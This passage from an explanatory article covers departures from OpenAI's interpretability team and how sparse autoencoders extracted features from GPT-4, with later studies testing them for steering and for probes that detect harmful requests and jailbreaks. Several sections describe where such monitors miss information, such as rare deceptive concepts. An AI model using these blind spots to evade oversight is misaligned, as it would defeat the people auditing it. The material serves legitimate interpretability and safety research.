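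Kokotajlo's count is one former employee's estimate, and it covers all long-term safety work, not just interpretability. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. If he was right, OpenAI's published papers may understate what its safety researchers were doing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

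The table covers everyone credited on the 2023 neuron paper or the June 2024 paper. "Unknown" means that neither the papers nor the press reports discussed above show whether the person left or stayed.

| Researcher | Latest OpenAI interpretability paper, 2023–2025 | Left OpenAI | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Neuron explanations, May 2023 | 15 February 2024 | Unknown |
| Steven Bills | Neuron explanations, May 2023 | By late August 2024 | Unknown |
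| Nick Cammarata | Neuron explanations, May 2023 | Unknown | Goodfire, an interpretability company |
| Ilya Sutskever | GPT-4 features, June 2024 | Mid-May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded |
| Jan Leike | GPT-4 features, June 2024 | 15 May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Jeffrey Wu | GPT-4 features, June 2024 | By late August 2024 | Unknown |
| Alec Radford | GPT-4 features, June 2024 | December 2024 | Independent research |
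| Gabriel Goh | GPT-4 features, June 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rajan Troll | GPT-4 features, June 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Henk Tillman | Monitoring with activations, April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Leo Gao | Weight-sparse models, November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tom Dupré la Tour | Autoencoder attribution, December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dan Mossing | Autoencoder attribution, December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

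The departures were concentrated among the team's leaders. In the 2023 paper's contributions statement, OpenAI credits Saunders and Wu with leading and managing the project, and Leike and Wu with managing the people who worked on it. All three had left by the end of August 2024. Wu's exit may have mattered most to the autoencoder work, since he had managed its core researchers, built the public website for viewing the features, and searched for safety-relevant features with his colleague Cathy Yeh.

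Three of the four people marked as main researchers in Gao and colleagues' paper stayed. Gao had written the code that trained the autoencoders, built the infrastructure for the GPT-4 experiments and run most of the tests of size and design. Dupré la Tour had built and tested competing kinds of autoencoder for comparison, and Tillman had worked on the automatic explanations. OpenAI therefore still employed people who knew how to repeat the experiment, but it had lost the managers who had argued for it and at least some of the compute that Leike's team had hoped for.

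Of the ten people who signed the 2023 paper on neuron explanations, five had certainly left OpenAI by December 2024, but Gao, Mossing and Tillman all published interpretability research from OpenAI the following year. Class notes that Atkinson and Feucht published in December 2024 call the makers of the explanations the "departed but not forgotten" OpenAI interpretability team, though perhaps only half of them had left.

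### The team from 2025

MIT Technology Review described Mossing in June 2025 as the leader of OpenAI's interpretability team. He had run many of the experiments behind the neuron explanations, including those that determined the prompts and scoring. He is not listed as an author of the June 2024 paper, but he appears in its acknowledgements for discussions about autoencoders and comments on a draft.

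New people did much of the work. OpenAI's June 2025 paper used autoencoders to find out why a model trained on bad advice starts to misbehave more generally. Only two of its eleven authors, Mossing and Dupré la Tour, had co-authored either of the earlier papers, and its first author, Miles Wang, was new to this line of work. Gao was first author of the November 2025 paper on weight-sparse models, in which nearly all connections are fixed at zero. Of his five co-authors, only Mossing had also worked on the neuron explanations.

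*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing published on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025, describes a method for finding the latents behind a particular bad answer. They wrote it "in collaboration with the Interpretability team", so a team with that name still existed, or existed again, nineteen months after OpenAI closed Superalignment. The post doesn't give the team's size or how much compute it had.

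According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker asked for its 2026 investigation to speak to OpenAI researchers who worked on existential safety, which concerns the risk that AI could cause human extinction. A company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." OpenAI did employ people who were looking inside its models for the causes of misbehaviour, but it no longer grouped them under a team whose stated purpose was to keep a superintelligence under control.

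## How does a sparse autoencoder pull 16 million features out of GPT-4?

OpenAI found the 16 million features by training a second neural network, a sparse autoencoder, on GPT-4's activations. The autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation vector using only a few active units (latents) out of a very large set. Researchers don't specify which concepts it should find. But if it can use only 32 latents to reconstruct the activation vector at "and" in "The cup fell off the table and", it will do best with latents for things that come up often in text, such as fragile objects or falling.

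Anthropic had already tried a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model in 2023. To make the method work on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues changed how the autoencoder picks its latents and found ways to stop most of them from falling out of use.

### What goes in

The researchers took vectors from GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through its layers. They wanted a point late enough for the stream to hold many features, but before the model specialises in predicting the next token. For GPT-2 small, they used a layer three quarters of the way through because early autoencoders for the last layer looked worse.

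GPT-4 processed the text in excerpts of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too short to bring out the model's most interesting behaviour. An autoencoder trained on such excerpts cannot learn a latent for, say, contradicting a statement made a page earlier.

The researchers then put every vector on the same scale. They subtracted the average of a vector's numbers from each number, then divided the result by its length. For example, (1, 5, 3) has an average of 3, so it becomes (−2, 2, 0) and then about (−0.71, 0.71, 0). Without this step, a vector ten times as long as the others would count a hundred times as much, because training minimises a squared error. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the vector at the first token is more than ten times as long as the others.

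### The standard autoencoder

The standard design has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation vector, z is the list of latent activations, and x̂ is the copy. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W_enc is the direction that one latent detects in x, and each column of W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the copy. The constant b_pre is a typical activation vector, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and b_enc can act as a threshold for each latent. The decoder's equation is the sum of directions from the first section, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the f's are the latent activations and the d's are the columns of W_dec.

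Training minimises this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second, an L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents at once to copy each vector, and training would do little to make each latent represent one concept.

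What researchers actually want to limit is the number of active latents, which they call L0. But this number stays flat until a latent switches on or off and then jumps, so it gives training no slope to follow. The sum of the activations does have a slope, but it also penalises latents for being strongly active. Suppose a single latent should have an activation of a. If it has an activation of f instead, its part of the loss is

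(a − f)² + λf

which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. So the penalty makes every active latent too weak by λ/2, however strongly its feature is present. This is called shrinkage.

Gao and colleagues tested trained autoencoders for shrinkage by fixing which latents were active and then adjusting their activations to reduce the reconstruction error. In the standard design, the activations tended to rise, as expected if the sparsity penalty had been keeping them too low.

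The penalty also controls sparsity only indirectly. Researchers choose λ, but they have to train the autoencoder to find out how many latents that value leaves active. To compare two designs at 32 active latents per token, they have to train each one several times with different values of λ.

### TopK

TopK removes the penalty. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

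z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

The loss is now just the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². The idea comes from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, and Gabriel Goh suggested it for the GPT-4 project.

An invented example shows the difference. The stream has three numbers, x = (4, 3, 0.5), and each autoencoder has four latents. For simplicity, both autoencoders look for and add the same directions, b_pre is zero, and there is no scaling step. A latent's value before any cut is the dot product of x and its direction, so the Korean latent's value is −0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −2. The standard autoencoder has λ = 1, and its best threshold subtracts 0.5 from every value.

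| Latent | Direction | Value before any cut | Standard, λ = 1 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile objects | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Falling | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Legal language | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Korean text | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Both autoencoders keep the same two latents. The standard one rebuilds x as (3.5, 2.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. TopK rebuilds it as (4, 3, 0), with an error of 0.25, because it loses only the weak trace of legal language.

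In the researchers' tests, TopK had lower error than the standard design for the same number of active latents, and the gap grew as the autoencoders got bigger. Shrinkage explains only some of this gap, since correcting the standard autoencoder's activations after training didn't fully close it. The researchers also tested other designs that avoid shrinkage, including the Gated autoencoder, which decides whether a latent is active separately from how strongly. It did about as well as TopK at 32,768 latents. The case for TopK therefore also depends on its simplicity, since the researcher sets the number of active latents directly.

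A drawback of TopK is that it gives every token exactly k latents, whether the token is a full stop or a technical term in a difficult sentence. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to fix only the average number of latents per token.

An autoencoder trained this way also overfits to its k. If researchers later let it use many more latents at once than in training, it reconstructs the activations less accurately. Adding a second loss, computed with 4k latents and weighted one eighth as much, fixes this but makes reconstruction slightly worse at k.

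### Dead latents

Under TopK, a latent that never ranks among the k largest doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training on reconstruction error can't adjust it to make it active again. By convention, a latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without activating. It still uses compute, because the encoder has to calculate a value for every latent before it can choose the largest.

In an autoencoder with 16.8 million latents and k = 32, the average latent would be active once in every 524,288 tokens, or about 19 times in 10 million (calculated from those two figures). Ten million tokens is therefore a long time for an average latent to stay inactive. But a working latent for something that appears once in 20 million tokens would usually be inactive for that long too, and so would be counted as dead.

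Anthropic had run into the problem of dead latents a few weeks earlier. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of the latents were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. If that trend continued, most of the money spent on a larger autoencoder would go to latents that never do anything.

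Gao and colleagues used two remedies. One was to start each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, so that W_enc is initially the transpose of W_dec (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). Each latent then begins by adding to the copy whatever it detects in the input. With unrelated random directions, a latent that detected "falling" might add something useless, and training might suppress it before it became useful. The two directions can drift apart afterwards.

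The other remedy gives the dead latents a job of their own. The researchers took the error left by the working latents, e = x − x̂, and had the dead latents with the highest values, typically 512 of them, try to rebuild it as ê. The loss becomes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

In the example above, TopK leaves an error of (0, 0, 0.5). The extra loss would push a dead latent that points partly in that direction further towards it, until the latent was useful enough to be among the top k on some text. This loss adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training.

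With both remedies, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. Without them, as many as 90% were dead in some tests, but those tests used a 2-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-2 small, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They also don't show that TopK itself keeps latents alive. The group's standard autoencoders, which used other remedies such as resetting dead latents during training, had about as few dead latents as the TopK ones, or fewer.

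### How the error falls with size

Researchers can estimate how large an autoencoder GPT-4 needs by training many small ones and looking for a trend. Gao and colleagues measured each by its normalised error, which is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation vector. A score of 0 is a perfect copy, and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

They did this in two ways. The first was to fix a compute budget and find the lowest error it could buy, without waiting for training to finish. The result for GPT-4, as given in the version that Gao and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025, is roughly

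error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining used (pretraining is the main stage of a language model's training). By arithmetic from this formula, a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute gives an error of about 0.31, and a hundred times as much gives about 0.24.

Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders, because a larger autoencoder can copy activations more accurately without having found better concepts. Choosing one latent out of 131,072 conveys 17 bits of information, while choosing one out of 16.8 million conveys 24. An infinitely large autoencoder could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would copy every vector perfectly with one active latent at a time, but it would be useless for understanding the model.

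The group also trained autoencoders until their error stopped improving, which gives the lowest error for each size. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Doubling the latents therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about twice as much compute to process, so total compute roughly triples. The exponent is approximate, since the researchers describe their individual fits for GPT-4 as noisy.

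They also point out that this trend has to break eventually. If the tokens grow more slowly than the latents, each latent has fewer examples to learn from, and at some size it would have almost none. The same exponent implies that going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million gives each latent about 5.5 times fewer activations during training.

### The law for size and sparsity together

A single formula covers the number of latents and the number of active ones, for autoencoders that have finished training:

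L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first part falls as n grows. The second part doesn't contain n, so a larger autoencoder wouldn't remove that error.

For k = 32 and n = 131,072, ln k is about 3.466 and ln n is about 11.78. The first exponent is −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, and exp(−1.514) is 0.22. The second exponent is −1.32 − 0.295 = −1.615, and exp(−1.615) is 0.20. The total is 0.42. With 16,777,216 latents, the first exponential falls to 0.10 and the total to 0.30. The same arithmetic for k = 128 gives the second row of this table.

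| Active latents per token (k) | Error with 131,072 latents | Error with 16.8 million latents | Part that doesn't shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

All of these numbers come from the formula, not from measurements. The plot of the fit covers autoencoders with roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so the column for 16.8 million is an extrapolation.

Multiplying the number of latents by 128 only reduces the error from 0.42 to 0.30 at k = 32. Adding more latents could remove another 0.10. Halving that 0.10 would take about 70 times as many latents, or 1.2 billion, if the formula still held so far outside its range. OpenAI similarly said in its announcement that mapping all of a frontier model's concepts might take "billions or trillions" of features.

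The researchers were surprised that part of the error doesn't shrink as the autoencoder grows, because a large enough autoencoder can in principle copy anything. They suspect that some of GPT-4's activity has little structure, so adding latents barely reduces the error there. To test this, they trained autoencoders on random noise, and the error fell much more slowly with size than it did for GPT-2 small's activations.

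This explanation is plausible, but I wouldn't treat the 0.20 as a measurement of the noise in GPT-4. The compute formula has a floor of 0.09, while the formula for finished autoencoders gives at least 0.157 for every k from 32 to 512. Unfinished autoencoders shouldn't have a lower floor than finished ones, so the floor probably depends a good deal on how the researchers fitted the curve.

The group also trained autoencoders on a series of models built like GPT-4, the smallest of which used about a millionth of its pretraining compute. For the same k, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added. Anyone who wants to use the method on each new, larger generation of models will therefore need a larger autoencoder to reach the same error.

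### The 16-million-latent run

OpenAI trained its largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, which works out to about 305,000 steps at the group's usual 131,072 tokens per step. The autoencoder was too big for one processor, so the researchers split it into 512 parts. Each part could find its own largest values, but these then had to be compared across all the parts at every step to find the top k overall. The researchers also wrote code that skips most of the multiplications by zero, which in theory makes training up to six times more efficient.

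A plot of error against compute in the ICLR version gives a rough idea of how much compute the autoencoders took to train. Its horizontal axis has marks at a billionth, a ten-millionth and a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The next mark, a thousandth, doesn't appear, so every run on the plot used less than 0.1% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 16-million-latent run is probably one of them, since the plot's colour scale goes up to 10 million latents. The plot probably doesn't include the compute used to run GPT-4 to produce the activations.

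Even so, Gao and colleagues say that compute constraints kept them from training the autoencoder until its error stopped improving. Their autoencoders with 65,536 latents seem to have needed between 2 and 8 billion tokens to reach that point, depending on the learning rate (how large a step training takes each time). If the number of tokens needed grows as the number of latents to the power of 0.65, scaling up 256 times gives roughly 75 to 290 billion tokens for the larger autoencoder, well above the 40 billion it was trained on. This is the clearest example of limited compute affecting the interpretability work, but it doesn't establish that the team's dispute with OpenAI's leadership caused the limit.

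### How Anthropic's recipe differed

Anthropic published its results for Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May 2024, sixteen days before OpenAI's. Anthropic kept the standard design with an L1 penalty, but multiplied each latent's activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Without this factor, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. OpenAI dealt with this problem by resetting every direction to length 1 after each training step.

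| | OpenAI, June 2024 | Anthropic, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Position in the model | Five sixths of the way through | Halfway through |
| Largest autoencoder | 16 million latents | 34 million latents |
| Active latents per token | Exactly k | Fewer than 300 on average |
| Dead latents in the largest | 7% | 65% |
| Working latents in the largest (arithmetic) | About 15 million | About 12 million |

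OpenAI therefore ended up with more working latents from an autoencoder half the size, but this doesn't show whose latents are easier to interpret. Templeton and colleagues report that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, which corresponds to a normalised error of 0.35 or less. The errors don't show which method is better either, because the two companies studied different models at different depths and with different numbers of active latents.

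Anthropic also chose its training lengths differently. For its largest autoencoder, it used its own scaling laws to find the number of training steps that would give the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget, an approach OpenAI's group thought unprincipled. Anthropic's loss included a penalty on active latents, so a larger autoencoder couldn't lower it just by using more of them at once. Templeton and colleagues still had "little confidence" that this loss was the best thing to optimise, but used it because a low loss tended to go with interpretable features.

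Anthropic found a latent in Claude for the Golden Gate Bridge, which was also active on pictures of the bridge even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Other latents responded to code errors, sarcasm and deception, and changing the activations of some of them changed Claude's behaviour in the expected direction. Anthropic warned against reading too much into the deception latents, since a model can represent the idea of lying without being deceptive.

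### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published the paper, its code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. According to the README of OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, the public code includes the training program, so other researchers can train autoencoders on any model whose activations they can record. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024) lists versions of the GPT-2 autoencoders with about 32,000 and 131,000 latents. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2023) lists an earlier OpenAI autoencoder for the same model, trained on its MLP neurons and dated December 2023.

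For GPT-4, OpenAI released a website where visitors can look up a latent from the 16-million-latent autoencoder and read passages on which it was active, but it didn't release the autoencoder's weights. It gave no reason in the announcement. The weights would have revealed how many dimensions GPT-4's residual stream has, which the paper leaves out, and they would have been hard to use without access to GPT-4's activations. As a result, outside researchers can't test whether a GPT-4 latent responds to new text, or change its activation to see what GPT-4 does.

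## How much of GPT-4 did the features explain, and did the method hold up?

When GPT-4 runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activity, it predicts text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the features were meaningful, mostly on GPT-2 small. In 2025, other researchers found that simpler methods usually did better than sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

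### Running GPT-4 on the copy

An autoencoder with a low reconstruction error might still lose the small part of an activation vector that makes "broke" a likely word after "The cup fell off the table and". To check for this, the researchers fed the reconstruction into the remaining layers of GPT-4 in place of the real residual stream and measured the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

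Earlier studies had turned this loss into a percentage by comparing it with the loss when the stream is all zeros:

share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the copy) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The 16-million-latent autoencoder scores 98.2% on this measure. Gao and colleagues give the figure only in a footnote and consider the measure too generous. Setting the stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor copy looks good by comparison.

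As an invented example, suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and the loss with zeros is 10.0. A score of 98.2% would mean a loss of about 2.14 with the copy. A much worse copy, with a loss of 2.8, would still score 90%, even though the model would typically give the right token less than half the probability it gave before.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* prefers to measure the loss by how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss. When GPT-4 ran on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations, that figure was 10% of GPT-4's own pretraining compute. A small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the example, the rise from 2.0 to 2.14 is less than 2% of the distance to 10.0, but a company might need ten times the compute to reverse it.

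The 10% figure is an average over ordinary text and covers a single layer, so it isn't the share of GPT-4 that the features explain, and it could hide the loss of a rare skill. It also doesn't measure whether the latents are intelligible, since 16 million unintelligible latents that reconstructed the layer equally well would get the same score. An auditor looking for rare deceptive behaviour would need to know what the reconstruction leaves out, because that information can't appear among the latents.

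### Probes, word patterns and ablations

The next test checked for features that a good autoencoder ought to find. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a person is a journalist or still alive. For each task, they took every latent in turn and fitted a classifier that sees only that latent:

probability of yes = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the latent's value, w and b are fitted constants, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The score for the task is the lowest loss among the latents.

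The researchers ran this test on both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. On GPT-4, the autoencoders beat a baseline that used single numbers from the residual stream instead of latents and had an average loss of 0.600. The scores also improved during training, although the training did not target these tasks. In the 16-million-latent autoencoder, latents suited to the tasks began to develop after about 10 billion tokens.

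The baseline was easy to beat. Always answering "50%" gives a loss of 0.69 on a task with equal numbers of yes and no examples, so the baseline's 0.600 is only a little better than guessing. The stream has no natural axes, so there was little reason to expect one of its numbers to match a concept. A classifier that used the whole activation vector would have been harder to beat, and later researchers chose that as their baseline. The test also reads each latent before the TopK cut, so a latent can pass on text where it would never be among the active ones. Gao and colleagues call the scores noisy and say the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

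The other two tests used only GPT-2 small. One measured how well simple word patterns, produced by the improved Neuron to Graph method, describe when a latent is active. The researchers built each set of patterns from up to 16 passages on which the latent was active and used another 16 to measure recall. In one example, precision was 0.97 and recall 0.56, so the latent was almost always active where the patterns matched, but the patterns covered only a little over half of its activity. In another, precision was 0.06 and recall 0.05.

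On average, latents were easier to describe in larger autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents per token. TopK autoencoders had more than 1.5 times the recall of standard ones, with slightly lower precision. But the measure only checks whether a latent is on or off. A tiny autoencoder with 2,048 latents and 512 active per token scored well because many of its latents were active almost everywhere, a pattern that is trivial to describe.

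Gao and colleagues also used the patterns to predict the latents' activations, rebuilt the stream from those predictions and ran GPT-2 on the result. This explained more of GPT-2 than pairs of adjacent tokens alone could. They tried the 2023 method of scoring English explanations for 400 random latents from each autoencoder, but found it hard to see any trend.

The ablation test asks what a latent does to the model's output. The researchers removed one latent at a time and recorded how the score of every token in the vocabulary changed, at that position and the following ones, 16 positions in all. If d stands for these changes, the effective number of outputs affected is

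(Σ|d|)² / Σd²

If removing a latent changes 100 outputs equally and leaves the rest alone, the measure is 100. Divided by the total number of outputs, the measure was 10% to 14% for the latents and 60% for single numbers in the residual stream. Completely random changes would give about 64%.

So the latents had much narrower effects than the baseline, which again consisted of numbers that nobody expected to be meaningful. But their effects were still too broad to read off easily. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 10% to 14% is equivalent to 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at each position. Some of this probably comes from many very small changes, which the formula also counts.

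The best number of active latents also differed between tests. Allowing more made the word patterns worse but improved the probe and ablation scores, until the number came close to the size of GPT-2's residual stream and those two scores got worse as well.

### What Gao and colleagues thought was missing

The researchers found many latents that looked meaningful. One in GPT-2 was active when an unexpected token broke a repeated pattern, and it raised the probability of further breaks. In GPT-4, they found latents for the same concept in several languages and for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. They also experimented with changing some of GPT-2's latents. Forcing a profanity latent to negative values produced significantly less profanity, although the model still copied some from the prompt.

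The researchers had either searched for these latents or found them by chance. When they looked at random passages on which latents were active, most GPT-2 latents still seemed interpretable, but they wrote that a "large fraction" of such activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". A GPT-4 latent might look like "algebraic rings" in its strongest examples but otherwise respond to unrelated text. They thought better techniques and greater scale might fix this. They gave no percentage, so the paper doesn't show how many of the 16 million latents have a single meaning.

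Besides the short excerpts, "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" lists as a limitation that much more work is needed to learn which metrics track usefulness in applications, and it suggests studying steering, anomaly detection and circuit finding. Researchers outside OpenAI went on to study usefulness, mostly with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders trained on its open Gemma 2 models.

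### Steering a model with a latent

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods of detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. It used 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, and two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training examples, which combined passages that GPT-4o-mini wrote to contain the concept with ordinary answers from the Gemma model.

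The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it. A score of 0.5 is chance. The test included hard cases in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

To test steering, the researchers added the concept's direction to the model's activations while it answered instructions unrelated to the concept. Another language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall, such as one that mentions the concept in every sentence but makes no sense.

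| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest such methods, takes the average activation vector on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. Prompting, which means telling the model in words to include the concept, beat the autoencoders on about 94% of the concepts.

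When the researchers used the training examples to choose a latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the autoencoders often had a latent that tracked the concept, but the automatic label had pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels are partly to blame, since labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. But 0.917 is only slightly better than the 0.914 scored by a classifier that only counted words, and choosing latents this way didn't improve steering.

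Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts. A latent active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They also checked whether each latent affected the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each latent. In several of the subject areas tested, these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

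This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA isn't direct, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the AxBench paper, which used different concepts. Prompting also did better with their labels, perhaps because the labels were simpler. On the concept rating alone, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed, so easier labels probably don't account for the whole gain. Their method also needs labelled posts, which weakens an autoencoder's usual advantage of needing no labels. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less suitable for products than for checking whether a label is right.

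### Using latents as detectors

A safety team might want to detect some property of a text, such as whether a user is asking for help with a crime. The usual tool is an activation probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for labelled examples. Latents could make better probes if each one represents a single concept, because a classifier that uses only a few relevant concepts should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in its training data.

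Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They mainly used the larger Gemma and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK autoencoders, the type OpenAI used. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples.

The study compared toolkits rather than individual methods. One hypothetical researcher has five standard kinds of probe, and another has those plus the autoencoder probes. For each dataset, each researcher picks the probe that does best on validation data, and the study compares their scores on separate test data. This prevents autoencoders from scoring higher merely because there are many of them to try. The second researcher chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and scored slightly worse on average.

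Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured latents. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare and flipped up to half of the labels. None of these changes gave the autoencoders a consistent advantage. The autoencoders did worse than an ordinary probe when the test data differed from the training data, for instance when the text was in another language.

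One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". One of the eight latents the method chose was for mentions of living rooms, and another was for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on the changed data by 0.024. Interpretable latents helped the researchers see what had gone wrong, but they had to check the latents against their labels to fix it.

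### Google DeepMind's decision

In 2024 the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do basic research on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving this research lower priority. They had tested whether latents could detect harmful intent in requests to the larger Gemma model, including jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's refusals).

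The training data combined harmful requests with harmless ones. Some of the harmless requests involved an innocent task on harmful text, such as counting its words. For the final test, the team used different datasets, jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, and this out-of-distribution set had 3,850.

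An ordinary activation probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on training and validation data and above 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single latent did worse. Probes that used about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar examples, but they did worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks, where the team had expected latents to help. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

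The team also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the original activations. These scored 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on the out-of-distribution set. The copy had therefore lost some of the model's information about harmful intent, and the loss was much harder to see on familiar data. An average over ordinary text, like the one behind OpenAI's 10% figure, could miss such a loss.

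Smith and colleagues called this experiment disheartening but not enough by itself to make them change direction. They also based their decision on AxBench, the 113-dataset study and an attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. This evidence isn't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind experiment and the 113-dataset study. The lack of clear successes elsewhere worried the team. They reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where autoencoders beat simple baselines.

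They concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon and might never do so, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They said they were not abandoning the method and still expected it to be useful in some situations. The team turned to other work, including model diffing and the study of models that researchers deliberately train to be deceptive. By December 2025 the change had gone further, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a move away from trying to understand models completely, towards work that the team can check on measurable tasks in current models.

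### Would another run find the same features?

Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting weights can learn different features, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If a second run on GPT-4 had produced a partly different set of 16 million features, the first set could hardly be a list of the concepts GPT-4 uses. OpenAI's quality metrics in 2024 did not include agreement between runs.

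Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual scores would reveal a failure to find the real features. They made artificial activations from known features. Each activation vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features out of a possible 3,200. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these vectors and checked how many of the true feature directions each one found.

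When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoder designs recovered almost none (one found 3 of 3,200), although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%.

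This result supports OpenAI's choice of TopK, but all four designs mostly found the most common features. That makes them less useful for finding rare concepts, and a concept that matters for safety, such as a plan to deceive the user, may be among the rarest in the training text.

For real activations, which have no answer key, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the directions that latents add to the copy never changed. In another, these directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points, and in a third, the directions that latents detect in the input were fixed. The researchers compared these with fully trained autoencoders on the smaller Gemma model:

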